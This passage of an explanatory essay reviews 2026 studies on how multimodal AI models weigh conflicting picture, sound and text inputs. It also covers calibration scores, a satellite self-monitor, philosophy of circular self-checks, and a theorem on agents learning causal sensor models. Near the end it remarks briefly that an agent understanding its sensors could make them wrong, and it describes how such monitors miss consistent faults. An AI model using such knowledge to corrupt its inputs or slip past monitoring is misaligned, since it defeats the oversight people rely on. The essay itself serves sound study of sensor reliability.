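These figures can overstate how often models mention a disagreement, because they also count refusals and answers that list all three sources without comment. With photos and real recordings, 95% of Gemma's few acknowledgements included a refusal and only 3% mentioned a disagreement, whereas Gemini's usually mentioned one. The figures can also miss mentions, because if an answer mentioned the conflict but confidently dismissed one source in favour of another, the team counted it as following the favoured source. The team also removed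 the reasoning that three of the models write before answering, so a model may have noted a conflict there and left it out of the answer.

### Why the right answer was to mention the conflict

Piao and colleagues balanced the answers across the sources and checked that every photo and recording was clear, so nothing in a sample indicates that one source is more reliable than another. If exactly one of three equally reliable sources is right, a model that always names one answer without a caveat will be wrong two times in three.

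A photo is normally better evidence than an unsupported sentence, so it is fair for a model to lean towards the photo. But the model should still tell the user that the two conflict, because the user may know where the files came from.

### Tests in which words win

Other studies from the same year found that models rely most on text. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) began with video, audio and text about the same subject, such as a barking dog, then replaced one or more of them with material about something else. People could identify the subject about equally well from each source alone. Across ten models, replacing only the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 percentage points. Replacing only the video lowered it by 6.1 points, and replacing the audio made little difference.

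*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) paired recorded speech with a transcript in which one detail was wrong, in 57,602 examples across eight languages. Billa warned the models that the transcript might be incorrect and told them to answer from what they heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, still followed the transcript 16.6% and 23.2% of the time. When Billa replaced the recording with an accurate transcript, so that both sources were text, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. The models could therefore follow the instruction, but did so less reliably when the source they were told to trust was audio.

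*Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 620 video clips in which the speaker's words suggest the wrong emotion, as in sarcasm. The best general-purpose model correctly judged whether the speaker's sentiment was positive or negative in 32.7% of the clips. Three models that could process the muted video became 46 to 53 percentage points less accurate when the team added a transcript.

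The form of the evidence may explain much of the difference from the results in which models mostly followed the picture. In Piao and colleagues' test, when the audio was a spoken claim, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the visual input in 50% of answers if it was a photo but 13% if it was a written sentence. When the visual input was a photo, Gemma followed the audio in 1% of answers if it was a natural recording but 25% if it was speech. Piao and colleagues suspect that this reflects training, since the parts of a model that process images learn mainly from what pictures show, while the parts that process audio often learn from transcribing speech. If so, models will favour a photo over a bark, and words over a tone of voice, when the two conflict.

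The way researchers choose their examples also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues kept a clip only if most of a panel of four text-only models misread its words, so the selection itself partly caused the low scores. Reversing a text-only model's answers would get 94.4% of the clips right without any sound or picture. The drop in scores after adding a transcript is better evidence, because it compares the same model on the same clips. In Billa's test, "text dominance" has a weaker meaning than elsewhere. Gemini and GPT-4o still followed the speech in most cases, though Qwen2-Audio followed the text in 63%.

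The tests even count different responses as correct when all three sources conflict. When Al Nazi and colleagues replaced two of the three sources, their human annotators still marked the original answer as correct at least 96% of the time, presumably because the multiple-choice options often matched only the remaining source. A model that declined to answer would lose marks on that test, although Piao and colleagues would count its response as correct.

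Models don't seem to rely consistently more on either pictures or text. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gradually blurred a picture or garbled a text while keeping the other clear. When the picture and text contained different arithmetic problems, five of six models shifted more strongly away from garbled text than from a blurred picture. With charts and written reports, all six shifted more strongly away from a blurred chart than from a garbled report, as did two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash. Replacing the charts with plain tables gave the same result.

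A source's role in the question also matters. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conflicts that have one right answer. In one kind, a video clearly shows what caused an event while a narrator confidently blames something else. Models averaged 33% on these, but 92% on another kind that also had contradictory audio. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73% on the whole test, while people scored 89%. The paper attributes 86–95% of the failures it analysed to a model committing to one source and ignoring the others.

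### Changing how models weigh their sources

The simplest way to change which source a model follows is to tell it which one is unreliable. Billa tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash in English and Japanese. Describing the transcript as deliberately corrupted reduced the rate at which the model followed it from 19% to 3.8%, while telling the model to completely ignore the transcript reduced the rate to 7.9%. Asking the model to transcribe the speech before answering instead raised the rate to 33%.

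Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, used ten examples to find 30 attention heads, out of more than 1,000, that strongly influence whether a model's answer follows the picture or the text. An attention head is a small part of a language model that controls how much each piece of the input affects the next step. On one set of conflicts, making those 30 heads give more weight to the picture raised the rate at which Qwen3-VL followed it from 47% to 80%, and making them give more weight to the text raised the rate of following the text from 42% to 87%. Someone outside the model still has to decide which source to trust.

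Piao and colleagues tried to make Gemma more willing to acknowledge a conflict. Before choosing each word, they ran the model once with all the inputs and once with only the sound and the question, then combined the two sets of word scores:

new score = 1.5 × score with sound only − 0.5 × score with everything

This method penalises words that the model favours mainly because of the picture. When every source was a claim in words, Gemma followed the picture in 39% of answers, down from 75%, and acknowledged the conflict in 39%, up from 7%. But it also followed the written text more often in all four conditions, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Accuracy on a general test fell from 38.4% to 37.4%, and the method needs extra computation for every word.

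*CAD* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further by estimating how reliable each source is for the question being asked. The method gets one prediction from the sound alone, one from the video alone and one from both together. It scores each single source by multiplying its relevance to the question by the gap in probability between its two most likely answers. If the relevance is 0.8 and the model gives its top two answers 70% and 20%, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If sound and video give the same answer separately but a different one together, the method takes the lower of their two scores as evidence against the combined answer. If the conflict is also large enough, it gives the single-source predictions more weight.

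This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni by 14.1 and 8.0 percentage points on two tests of whether sound makes models imagine sights and vice versa. Deng and colleagues note that the score is not a probability. The predictions are not independent, because they come from the same model. The score is also higher when answers are decisive, so a frozen camera with a sharp picture could score highly.

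Training has had smaller effects so far. Wang and colleagues trained a model to judge words, voice and face separately, and left out part of the usual training signal wherever those judgements disagreed. Accuracy on clips with misleading words rose from 58.8% to 61.7%, which is no better than answering "negative" every time (61.9%). A stricter version reached 63.0%, but it also relied less on words when they were right. On 280 clips where the words were right and the face or gesture misled, its accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 93.6% for the first version.

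### When a driving model's explanation changes

A model's output can also show signs of a problem that the model doesn't report. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and gives a short reason, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios, first with clean camera images and then with each of eight simulated disturbances: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, a darkened picture and a brightened one.

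The explanation changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons. When it did, the planned path differed from the clean one by an average of 21.8 metres, 5.3 times the 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. These figures are larger than the typical gap between the paths because the measure combines 64 points along the path into one number. A path that is one metre off at every point scores 8 metres, so 21.8 is equivalent to being about 2.7 metres off throughout, and 4.1 to about half a metre. A different path also isn't always worse, since the average distance from the route the car really took rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 metres under the heaviest noise.

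Priyadershi and Frtunikj then counted any change in wording as an alarm and any path difference above 5 metres as a dangerous event. The table shows how the alarm performed.

| Disturbance | Alarms that were right | Events caught | False alarms when the path barely changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 82% | 79% | 4% |
| Light fog | 82% | 77% | 4% |
| Heavy fog | 84% | 60% | 10% |
| Darkened picture | 84% | 64% | 13% |
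| Heaviest noise | 85% | 63% | 27% |

The alarm worked best in mild conditions. Under the heaviest noise, it missed more than a third of the events because the path changed without any change in the explanation.

A changed explanation is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the model has detected a problem with its cameras, because the new explanations still describe the road rather than the picture. In one example, the model first gave a reason about keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. When it no longer detected that vehicle, it said just as confidently that nothing needed attention. The explanation and the path may both depend on the same damaged picture features, in which case neither is a check on the other.

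The alarm also needs an explanation of the same moment from a clean picture, which a car on the road doesn't have. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but they have not tested this. An explanation should also change when the car ahead turns off the road, so a change could mean a new scene or a bad camera. Another camera might settle the question, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) report that they disturbed all the cameras together in *When and How Severely*, a follow-up with the same eight disturbances.

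### How to score doubt

A model that did report doubt would need a score that rewards the right amount. Suppose a model states a probability p that each picture it receives is false. The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the picture is false and 0 if it is genuine. Lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) instead groups pictures that received similar probabilities. For each group, it takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of pictures that were false, then averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

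The table shows both scores for four imaginary models, each given 100 pictures, 20 of them false. A stated probability above 50% counts as an alarm.

| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | False pictures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every picture | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| 20% for every picture | 0 | 0.16 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| 90% for 50 pictures, including all 20 false ones; 0% for the rest | 0.25 | 0.245 | 20 of 20 | 30 of 80 |
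| 90% for 20 pictures, 18 of them false; 2.5% for the rest | 0 | 0.038 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 80 |

Like the forecaster in the first section who always predicts the average, the second model has a perfect ECE but can't pick out a false picture. The Brier score separates it from the fourth model, which is equally well calibrated but far more informative. The third model catches every false picture but gets the worst scores because it raises so many false alarms on clean input.

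A test that contains only corrupted pictures would not reveal that last problem and would rank the third model first. Rarity also matters, as it did for terrain warnings. If only one picture in 1,000 were false, fewer than 4% of the fourth model's alarms would be right, but its stated confidence would still be 90%.

Published measurements mostly concern a model's confidence in its answer rather than its confidence in a sensor. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) asked models to rate their own confidence as low, medium or high. For four models, corrupting text, picture and sound together raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.8 to 10.5 percentage points, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 17% to 32%. The models became less accurate but did not lower their confidence enough to match.

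Al Nazi and colleagues also compared how often models declined to answer with how often people judged that they should. Models declined too often when two sources were false and too rarely when all three were. Asking them to reason step by step brought most of them closer to human judgement but made them more overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning made Gemini 2.0 worse at declining. With all three sources replaced, its rate of correct responses fell from 81% to 51%. The score for declining compares only overall rates, so a model could score well by declining the right number of questions, even if they were the wrong ones.

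### A running record for each kind of output

All of these tests assess one answer at a time, but a faulty sensor usually stays faulty. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence over time. It tracks a model that estimates how much of each satellite heat image is water, land, cloud, ice or snow, and two kinds of cloud shadow. The monitor keeps a separate record for each of the six categories, since a fault may spoil one estimate but not another.

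The monitor asks the model about each image in six different wordings and measures how much the six estimates differ. It then expresses the disagreement as z, the number of standard deviations above or below what is normal for clean images, and updates a running total S:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − 0.25)

The total, S, rises when disagreement persists and falls back towards zero when disagreement is ordinary. When S passes about 14.5, the system stops using that output. If disagreement stayed one standard deviation above normal, S would grow by 0.75 per image and cross the threshold after 20 images. Mousist chose the threshold so that, in simulated runs on clean images, at least one of the six outputs would raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

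Mousist then added gradually stronger stripes to 135 test images. The monitor switched off the outputs for ice and snow, land, and cloud shadow, all of which had become less accurate. The average error for ice and snow had grown from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points by the end. The monitor left the output for clouds on, although its error had risen from 12.8 to 15.0 points. When Mousist blurred the images instead, the monitor switched off five outputs. Four had become less accurate, but the error for ice and snow had fallen slightly.

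The monitor is useful because it needs no correct answers and no access to the model's internals. But it measures only disagreement, so it can't detect an error when a damaged image leads to the same wrong estimate under all six wordings. Similarly, two vanes on the Lufthansa flight froze at similar angles, so comparing them did not reveal the fault. The monitor also can't distinguish a degraded sensor from unfamiliar terrain. In this version, an output that the monitor has switched off stays off. The 135 images came from only 15 scenes, so the results are a first demonstration and don't establish how reliable the monitor would be in orbit.

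### Conflicts that a model could investigate

The tests leave out the case that matters most for a machine with sensors, where one source is less reliable and the model could find out which. Piao and colleagues deliberately made all three sources equally trustworthy and left clues about reliability to future work. Billa told the model which source to follow, and Pan and colleagues set the preference from outside. Mukherjee and colleagues used conflicts that have a right answer, but the model has to work it out from the content of a single example, with no record of each source's past performance.

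Pan and colleagues' blurring experiments come closest. Given only a picture, Qwen3-VL answered correctly 85% of the time when the picture was sharp and 65% when it was heavily blurred. When a text contradicted the picture, the model followed the picture 47% of the time when it was sharp and 3% when it was heavily blurred. Favoring the text may be sensible if the model has to choose, since it can read the text much better. But the clarity of a source doesn't establish whether it is true. The frozen pictures in the last section were clear but false.

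To test the missing case, in which one source is persistently unreliable, researchers would give the model a history in which, for example, the microphone had repeatedly contradicted two other sources that later proved right. The model would also be able to check its inputs by asking for another picture or moving the camera. Researchers could then score whether it identified the bad source, how well calibrated its stated probability was, and whether it chose a check that could show which source was wrong. The test would need long stretches in which every source was reliable, to measure how often the model raised a false alarm.

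## Can an instrument be checked by its own readings?

The test proposed at the end of the last section depends on a record of when a sensor was right and when it was wrong. If the sensor's readings are checked only against themselves, the record will show no errors even when the sensor is faulty, so it will be useless. Philosophers have known about this kind of circular reasoning since antiquity, and since 2000 they have often used a fuel gauge as an example. They disagree about how to rule it out without also ruling out trust in our own eyes.

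### The driver and the fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel introduced the example of Roxanne as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts, Roxanne is a driver whose fuel gauge works well, but she has never checked it. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. Since she also knows what the gauge reads, she concludes that it was right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

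Every step seems justified under reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, the gauge is in fact reliable, and so is generalising from many cases. She is therefore justified in trusting the gauge without ever having looked in the tank. Vogel called this bootstrapping and took it to show that reliabilism is false. Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that blaming the generalisation doesn't help, because if Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she can reach her conclusion from a single reading.

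Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory, not just reliabilism, on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable. McBride (2017) gives an example in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*. A table looks red, so you conclude that it is red. If it is red, it is not a white table under red lights. You have apparently ruled out trick lighting without checking the lights. Cohen calls this easy knowledge. In a later paper, he adds that theories that base justification on evidence face much the same problem.

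According to Titelbaum, the problem is that an investigation that can't count against a conclusion can't support it either. Before her first reading, Roxanne can predict that every reading will "match" the tank. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, which must be true if he is one and convincing lies if he isn't. The king will hear favourable stories either way, so he learns nothing, even if every story is true. A machine with a spoofed sensor can be in the same position, because the reading stays the same whatever the world is like.

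### What the self-check adds

Bayes' rule gives the same verdict. As with a stolen video that looks just like a live one, the evidence (here, a reading that matches what the driver believes about the tank) is equally likely under both explanations:

P(match | reliable gauge) / P(match | unreliable gauge) = 1 / 1 = 1

If a driver's belief about how much fuel is in the tank comes only from the gauge, the reading will match the belief whether or not the gauge works. A match is equally likely with a working gauge and a broken one, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of matches changes the odds that the gauge is reliable.

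In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) traces the error to counting the same evidence twice. Roxanne observes only a series of readings. Her beliefs about the tank come from those readings, so they can't raise the probability that the gauge is reliable any further than the readings did. Beddor also argues that reliabilists can accept this diagnosis, because under certain conditions Bayesian updating is the most reliable method available.

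A dipstick gives a different result. Suppose it is accurate, the gauge has five marks, a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time, and a broken one points to a mark at random. (The figures are invented.)

| Evidence | Probability that the gauge works |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| 100 readings that match what the driver inferred from them | 50% |
| One reading that matches the dipstick | 83% |
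| Three readings that match the dipstick | 99% |
| One reading that doesn't match the dipstick | 6% |

The dipstick can support the gauge because it could also have contradicted the gauge. Titelbaum complains that philosophers who recommend "independent" checks say very little about what independence requires. The calculation suggests that it requires a match to be less likely if the gauge is broken than if it works. A second dial wired to the same float in the tank fails this test when the float sticks, because both dials then show the same wrong level. The two vanes that froze at similar angles on the Lufthansa flight also failed it.

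A driver can sometimes detect a faulty fuel gauge without a dipstick. If the gauge reads "full" after 500 km, it is probably stuck, because driving uses fuel. This inference depends on the driver's background knowledge as well as the readings. Titelbaum rules out this check by imagining that Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds fuel every day before she looks, so that she can't infer anything from a pattern in the readings. The technicians who helped the Lufthansa crew could compare the readings with what they knew about how a working vane behaves in flight.

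### Where trust can start

Roxanne can check her gauge by opening the tank. A machine that gets all its evidence through sensors can't check the whole set against anything else, and people are in a similar position with their senses. If we may trust a source only after showing that it is reliable, we need a second source to show this, then a third to show that the second is reliable. The number of sources is finite, so we eventually have to rely on one we have already used. James Van Cleve concludes that a theory must either allow some bootstrapping or accept scepticism. Others have tried to avoid both options.

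*The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (Pryor, 2000) defends dogmatism, the view that perception can justify a belief without prior proof that perception is reliable. If it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, that alone justifies you in believing there is one, as long as you have no reason to doubt it. A robot built on this principle could act on its camera from the first picture and would stop trusting it as soon as it had a reason for doubt. But the frozen pictures in the robot arm experiments looked normal, so a robot that waited for a suspicious picture would have kept trusting them.

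White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, objects that an appearance alone can't justify dismissing the possibility that it is misleading. Suppose that 10% of the tables in a showroom are red, 1% are white tables under red lights, and the rest look the colour they are. You see a table that looks red. The probability that it is red rises from 10% to 91%, but the probability of trick lighting also rises, from 1% to 9%. Because the appearance is evidence for trick lighting, White concludes that you need independent grounds to dismiss it. Some dogmatists reply that the calculation starts from the belief that the table looks red, while their claim is about the experience itself. It is hard to see how that distinction would apply to a machine, where the reading is a number either way.

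The lidar calculation in the first section had the same structure, since one report made both an obstacle and a compromised lidar more likely. To meet White's demand, the machine would need a prior probability that each sensor is faulty or compromised. A machine has a better chance of meeting this demand than a person does, because its designers can test its sensors with other instruments before they switch it on.

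Crispin Wright agrees with White that something must be in place before perception can justify anything, but *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007) explores the idea that this need not be evidence. We may have an "entitlement" to take some things for granted, because no inquiry could begin otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that this shows only that assuming our senses work is practical, not that they do work. A general entitlement to trust one's sensors also doesn't help to set the prior for compromise, on which the lidar calculation depended heavily.

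Anyone who tries to show that perception is reliable by compiling its track record has to use perception to check the entries. William Alston accepted that this is circular, but held that the argument can still justify its conclusion, provided that perception is in fact reliable. He admitted that this is a meagre result, because crystal-ball gazing, if it were reliable, could be justified by its own record in the same way. A circular argument also cannot remove an existing doubt, since anyone who doubts the source will doubt the entries too.

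Alston's position applies to a machine's sensors taken together, but it makes the machine's situation sound worse than it is, because a circular test can sometimes reveal that the sensors are unreliable. Alvin Goldman observed that if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, we would notice the mass of contradictory beliefs it gave us, but we might not notice a systematic error. A machine that compares all its sensors with each other can therefore discover scattered faults, but not a deception that keeps every reading consistent, as when one transmitter imitates all the navigation satellites. The prior has to cover that case and come from outside the readings, so White's position seems the most useful of the four to a designer.

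### When the doubt is about the reasoner

An accurate reading can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the judgement that interprets it is impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes two examples from David Christensen. In one, a doctor diagnoses an embolism and is then reminded that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. In the other, a pilot calculates that there is enough fuel to reach an airport 50 miles beyond the planned one, then notices that the aircraft is at 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement without the pilot noticing. The missed sleep and the altitude are evidence about how well the doctor and the pilot are likely to have reasoned, rather than about the patient or the fuel. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence.

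Christensen points out that this kind of doubt applies to a particular reasoner. Red lighting gives anyone a reason to distrust the colour of the table, but the pilot's altitude gives no reason to distrust the answer to somebody on the ground who did the same sum with the same figures. Machines have both problems. A dirty lens gives every program that uses the picture a reason for caution, while evidence that one detector is overconfident is a reason to doubt only that detector.

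Suppose the pilot's sum was correct. In *Dispossessing Defeat*, González de Prado argues that caution is rational even when the self-doubt turns out to be misleading. That seems right for the pilot, who can't check the sum by redoing it with the same impaired judgement. A fingertip oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, would give better evidence. Some philosophers hold instead that the pilot should keep believing the answer, because the fuel figures support it. But the pilot would then have to think something like "I have enough fuel, but my evidence may not show it", and could explain being right only as luck.

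### From 90% to 70%

How far should confidence fall? Roush, in *Second Guessing*, gives an exact rule:

P( q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y ) = y

If you hold a claim q with confidence x, and you learn that the objective probability of such claims being true when you hold them with that confidence is y, your confidence in q should become y. Roush derives this rule from the Principal Principle, under which your confidence in a claim should match what you take its objective probability to be. Your confidence of x and your record at that confidence together imply that the objective probability of q is y.

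Suppose a detector gives a 90% probability that there is a pedestrian ahead, and its past reports at 90% were right 70% of the time. The system should use 70%. If those reports had been right 97% of the time, it should use 97%, so the rule can also raise confidence. The detector's current report still matters, because it determines which past reports to compare it with. Reports at 60% may have a different error, or none.

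The correction can reverse a conclusion. Say a second, independent sensor gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not anyone is there, and it reports an empty road. The probability of a pedestrian falls from 90% to 69% without the correction, and from 70% to 37% with it. The correction therefore changes the conclusion from "probably a pedestrian" to "probably no pedestrian", though a car should still brake at 37%.

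The record of the detector's reliability may itself be uncertain, and *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to that case. If there is a 60% chance that the detector is right 70% of the time at this level, and a 40% chance that it is right 90% of the time, the extended rule gives the weighted average, 78%.

One complaint about rules of this type is that they don't reward good reasoning. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and the evidence supports Anton's. They then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. On a simple version of the rule, each should now be 60% confident in their own conclusion, even though Ana blundered. This is uncomfortable, but a rule to follow the evidence correctly wouldn't help Ana, because she thinks she already did.

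### Doubts about the record

Somebody also has to establish which of the detector's past reports were right, and this raises the same problem as the fuel gauge. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article mentions a doctor who builds an excellent track record by marking each past diagnosis correct if he feels confident of it. A detector scored against its own output would get an equally good record. The 70% figure is informative only if the past reports were checked independently, for example by people who went and looked.

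Roush also considers the worry that the rule never stops. Once confidence has moved from 90% to 70%, one can ask how reliable the reasoner is at 70%, correct again, and so on. Roush replies that each round raises a new question and needs new evidence. The second round requires a record of claims that began at 90% and were corrected to 70%, not of all claims held at 70%. Most people lack that record, so they should stop. Roush writes, "What we have is not a regress but a policy." In a detector that always applies the same correction, a second correction changes nothing, because the reports corrected from 90% to 70% are the same reports that began at 90%, and 70% of those are true.

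It is harder to decide which past cases to count. Imagine 1,000 reports at 90%, of which 700 were right:

| Conditions | Reports at 90% | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| Night | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

At night the system should use 30%, not 70%. Roush recommends using the most specific class that one has reason to think relevant and for which one has data. That is sensible, but more specific classes usually have less data. If only ten of the reports came on rainy nights and six of those were right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. The designer has to choose between a large class that may not fit and a small one that gives an imprecise estimate, and the rule doesn't specify how to weigh fit against precision.

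The most serious difficulty for a machine with enemies is that its sensors' track record may predate an attack. Suppose reports made with 90% confidence have been right 70% of the time, and an attacker then starts causing false reports at that level, until they make up a third of the total. The share that are true drops to 47%, but the old record still gives 70%. A clever attacker would target the confidence level with the best record. If reports at 99% have been right 99% of the time, the rule would still assign 99% confidence to a false report at that level. The altered sensors described in the camera section, which behave normally until an outside signal triggers them, could build up an excellent record before the attack.

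Bayesians can point to theorems on which misleading evidence stops mattering in the long run, but these assume that the world isn't systematically deceptive, and an attacker makes it so. Roush's rule lets a machine allow for an attack, because the rule requires an estimate based on everything relevant to one's reliability. Roush's list includes the chance that someone has given you a mind-altering drug, and a compromised sensor is the machine's equivalent. But the machine can't estimate the chance of an attack from a record from a period without attacks, just as it couldn't estimate a gauge's reliability from the gauge's own readings.

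### Tests that can fail

More readings from a suspect sensor are therefore less useful than a reading from a source that would fail differently. That source can be the better check even if it is less precise. A crude dipstick, for example, checks a fuel gauge better than an expensive second dial on the same float. The same applies to judgement, so a pilot would learn more by having someone on the ground repeat a calculation than by repeating it three times in the cockpit.

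If watching an instrument can't show whether it works, doing something that should change its reading can. If the driver pours ten litres from a marked can into a half-empty 50-litre tank, a working gauge should rise by a fifth of its range, while a stuck one won't move. A robot can test its camera by turning it and checking whether the picture shifts as it should, which would expose a frozen picture at once.

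Acting doesn't entirely free the machine from Alston's circle. It can identify the movement it commanded without a sensor, but it needs its joint sensors to check whether the motors made that movement. Acting does give it a prediction that a false reading would have to match, and a fault will seldom match it by chance. An attacker who can observe the movement and alter the picture quickly enough may still match it, like the face-swapping software that responds live to a bank's challenges. Unpredictable movements are therefore better tests than routine ones.

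Some tests are too risky to run. The pilot could check the fuel calculation by flying to the more distant airport, but it would be wiser to land at the nearer one and measure the fuel there.

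## Must a capable agent model its sensors, and what else could it use the model for?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather using a weather station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. After training, the system learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If it only repeated the report, it would say there was no wind even during a gale. A sufficiently capable system would ignore the gauge and answer based on how often the wind blows there and on the other measurements.

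In most of the earlier cases, designers built the machine's sensor model by hand. The weather example suggests that a capable enough agent might acquire one in training, even if no one intended it. A 2024 theorem supports this under strict conditions. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that understands how its sensors can be wrong could also use that understanding to make them wrong.

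### A jam as a changed arrow

Friedl and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A simple diagram for the weather agent might have arrows from a storm to wind and rain, from the wind to the gauge reading, and from the reading and the rain to the agent's answer. The reward depends on the answer and on the wind itself, because somebody checks the answers against another station.

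Each variable has a rule that gives its probabilities for each state of its direct causes. For the gauge, the rule is P(reading | wind), the textbook sensor model from the first section. When the gauge jams, only this rule changes. The reading is now "no wind" whatever the wind does, so it gives no information about the wind. An agent that has learned the rules separately can replace this one and keep the rest, which an agent that has only learned which answers go with which reports cannot do.

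Suppose it is windy on 60% of days, a working gauge is right 95% of the time, and rain falls on 50% of windy days and 20% of calm ones. (The figures are invented.)

| Report | Probability of wind if the gauge works | Probability of wind if it has jammed |
|---|---|---|
| "No wind", rain | 16% | 79% |
| "No wind", dry | 5% | 48% |

If the agent learns on a rainy day that the gauge has jammed, it should change its answer from "calm" to "windy". To get this right, it needs to know how often the wind blows and how wind and rain are related, neither of which mattered much while the gauge worked.

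The reward matters too. If the agent were rewarded for matching the station's own report, "no wind" would still be the best answer after the jam, and the agent would have no use for the rest of the diagram.

### What the theorem proves

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, measure an agent by its regret, the gap between the reward it can expect and the most any agent could expect from the same inputs. They consider agents that keep their regret low under a large set of changes to the environment, such as the jam. They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act under each change, and what it earns for each outcome, can reconstruct an approximate causal diagram of the environment, including the probabilities. The reconstruction uses no other information about the environment's causal links or probabilities, so the agent's behaviour must already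 encode them.

If the agent is perfect, the reconstruction is exact. If its regret is small, the errors in the probabilities are at most roughly proportional to the regret, though the reconstruction may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to act with low regret.

The conditions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including holding it at a fixed value or shifting it by a constant, with random mixtures of these changes, and with the loss of some of its inputs. It must know which change has occurred, and its decision must not affect the part of the world on which its reward depends. A weather reporter meets this last condition, but a robot arm does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that act on the world, and Friedl and colleagues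 cite a partial extension.

The theorem also excludes tasks in which one policy is best in all circumstances, since an agent could succeed at them without learning anything about its environment. It covers "almost all" environments, except for finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how widely the outcomes vary but never their average, and so never affects which decision is best.

### Finding the point where the answer flips

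The proof depends on finding the exact odds at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a researcher wants to know e, the probability that a working gauge shows "no wind" when the wind is blowing. The researcher hides every input except the gauge and tells the agent that one of two things is true. With probability q, the wind is blowing and the gauge responds as usual. Otherwise, the air is still and something holds the gauge at "no wind".

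The gauge shows "no wind". If the agent earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it should answer "windy" when

q·e > 1 − q

The left side is the probability that the wind is blowing and the gauge has missed it. The right side is the probability that the air is still. The researcher raises q until the answer flips from "calm" to "windy". At that point the two sides are equal, so

e = (1 − q) / q

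An agent whose answer flips at q = 95.2% is acting as if the gauge misses 5% of winds, and one whose answer flips at 83.3% is acting as if it misses 20%. An agent loses reward if its answer flips far from the right point, so an agent with low regret must flip close to it. Richens and Everitt repeat this for each variable, starting with those that directly affect the reward or the agent's decision and working back through their causes.

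### When this covers a sensor

A gauge doesn't cause the wind, so its reading affects the reward only through the agent's decision. The theorem still covers such variables, which are a separate case in the proof. But the theorem's conclusion about a sensor holds only if the changes the agent copes with include failures of that sensor.

An agent that has always had a working gauge could answer well in every kind of weather by treating the reading as the wind itself. It would fail if the gauge jammed, so the theorem doesn't apply to it or to a robot policy that succeeds by repeating memorised movements. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still contain part of the causal model, but they have not proved which part.

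The theorem assumes the agent knows which change has occurred, so it doesn't show that the agent can detect a jam for itself. Coping with an unannounced jam is harder, though, so it requires at least as much knowledge. The diagram can also include the gauge's condition as a separate variable with an arrow to the reading. An agent that also copes with changes to that variable must have learned how often the gauge jams. That frequency and the rule for the reading together give the same information as the first section's explicit sensor model.

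This reduces the difference between making a system insensitive to bad readings and having it infer the sensor's condition. A system trained on corrupted inputs until it coped almost perfectly with every kind of sensor failure would contain the information in a sensor model, even if nobody had designed one. The robot arms trained on six kinds of image corruption were very far from coping that well.

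The theorem also doesn't show that the model is explicit. Richens and Everitt write that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning someone could work out the model from the policy. A huge table listing the best answer for every report and every possible jam would satisfy the theorem, but it would have no entry for "the gauge has jammed" that a maintenance crew could read. A weather agent could answer "windy" at the right times without being able to explain why it no longer follows the gauge.

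### Many goals instead of many changes

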